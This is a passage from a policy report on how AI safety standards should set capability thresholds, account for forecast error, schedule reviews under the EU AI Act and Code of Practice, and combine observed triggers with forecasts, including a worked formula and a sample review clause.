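In the survey of benchmark scores for 2025, the actual rise on the four benchmarks was up to 1.9 times the median forecast. The table uses this largest error, with D at 80%, k at 0.2 and growth of 14 index points a year. It assumes that, between assessments, a company's models can improve as fast as the frontier.

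| Next assessment in | Action level if the growth forecast is right (r = 1) | Action level with an allowance for past error (r = 1.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 51% |
| 6 months | 50% | 22% |
| 12 months | 20% | 2% |

If models are assessed yearly, the margin for error lowers the action level so far that the threshold would cover almost every model that can do the test at all. Assessing them every three months gives the same protection with a much higher action level. A committee that finds its margin too restrictive should therefore consider more frequent assessments before accepting a smaller margin.

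The margin offers more protection when it is based on more past errors. If the next error comes from the same process as n earlier ones, each of the n + 1 errors is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding all the others. With four benchmarks, there is a 20% chance that progress will exceed the forecast by more than the margin, and a committee that wants 10% needs nine past errors. In practice the protection is weaker, because the four errors come from a single year and a single survey.

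Weak elicitation and failing safeguards need their own allowances. Suppose retests with better tools have typically raised results by the equivalent of five index points. Subtracting those points as well lowers the six-month action level from 22% to 9%. For safeguards, suppose a company assumes that its filters stop 90% of attacks, but similar filters have stopped only 60%. If the company's filters perform like the similar ones, four times as many attacks get through as it assumed. If expected harm doubles with every 20-point rise in score, as in the earlier cyber example, that error increases expected harm as much as a 40-point rise would.

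Under Measure 7.2, companies must describe their margins in detail in their reports to the AI Office. The Office could compare each margin with what later assessments found, and after a few years it would have a record of errors specific to these models.

### Review duties in the EU's rules

The AI Act requires the Commission to keep its compute threshold in line with the state of the art. This duty is a triggered review in which the Commission also decides whether the trigger has occurred.

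The Code requires a company to bring forward the yearly reassessment of its safety framework if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The Code's examples include a serious incident or near miss, a material change in how the company develops models, and a likely future change in a model's capabilities. The reassessment must also consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, so the company can't do it properly without a forecast.

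Each new version of the framework needs a changelog of what changed and why. The company must also state, in its report on each model, the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. A standard could similarly list, next to each threshold, the findings that would invalidate it, such as a measured growth rate outside the range the committee assumed.

The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked for a regular review of the Code, for example every two years, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with it. Companies would know when to expect changes, and in very rare cases emergency updates could take effect immediately. Two years is reasonable for rules about process but too long for a number tied to capability, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 100-fold in that time.

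The chairs also named remedies that don't depend on the review cycle. The Commission could give companies a fast way to contest the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests letting regulators with technical expertise grant quick exemptions. Such exemptions help when a threshold has become too low, but they do nothing about dangerous models that a threshold misses.

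### Observed triggers or forecasts

A committee could avoid forecasts and act only on what it observes. The forecasting record gives some support for this. The biorisk panel forecast when AI would match expert virologists, and a rule that relied on that forecast would have taken effect more than five years late. A rule triggered by the test result would have taken effect as soon as a model achieved it. Companies also find it harder to dispute a published score than a panel's opinion.

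Ivezic makes the same argument about quantum computing. He would rather track measurable progress in the hardware than ask experts once a year, because measurements can change as soon as a new result appears. He has a stake in the question because he promotes his own scoring framework. But he also thinks that whether the figure is 28% or 49% makes no practical difference to whether organisations should begin migrating now, because migration takes so long.

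Lead time is the main objection to relying on observation alone. A trigger has to come early enough for safeguards to be ready, so somebody has to decide how far below the danger level to put it. If safeguards take L months and the time horizon doubles every D months, the trigger for a danger level H* belongs at

H* / 2^(L/D).

Suppose a committee considers a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous. The table shows where it would have to set the trigger if safeguards take ten months, as in the earlier example.

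| Horizon doubles every | Trigger level |
|---|---|
| 7.2 months (half as fast as now) | 61 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR's recent rate) | 23 hours |
| 1.8 months (twice as fast) | 3.4 hours |

Choosing among these levels means choosing a growth forecast. The best models can already complete tasks of about 40 hours, so if a committee wrote this rule today, models would already be past the 23-hour trigger. If the committee also had to write the standard, for a total lead time of 30 months, the trigger at METR's recent rate would be half an hour.

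If the committee sets a lower trigger of 3.4 hours and growth continues at the recent rate, developers will start preparing 20 months before the crossing instead of ten. The committee has to decide whether protection against faster growth is worth ten months of early work. It weighs acting early against acting late in the same way when it chooses a date.

Observation and forecasting work best in the same clause. An observed trigger catches progress that the panel didn't expect, and a forecast can start a review when progress is about to speed up but no test result shows it yet. A committee could write:

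> The maintaining body starts a review when a model reaches the trigger level, or when the forecasting panel estimates a more than 10% chance that a model will cross the threshold within ten months, whichever comes first. The trigger level is the level from which models would cross the threshold in ten months if they improved at twice the past year's rate. If the review takes longer than three months, the next tier's safeguards apply until it ends.

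The last sentence settles what happens if the reviewers can't agree. Without it, anyone who preferred the old rules could keep them in force by prolonging the review.
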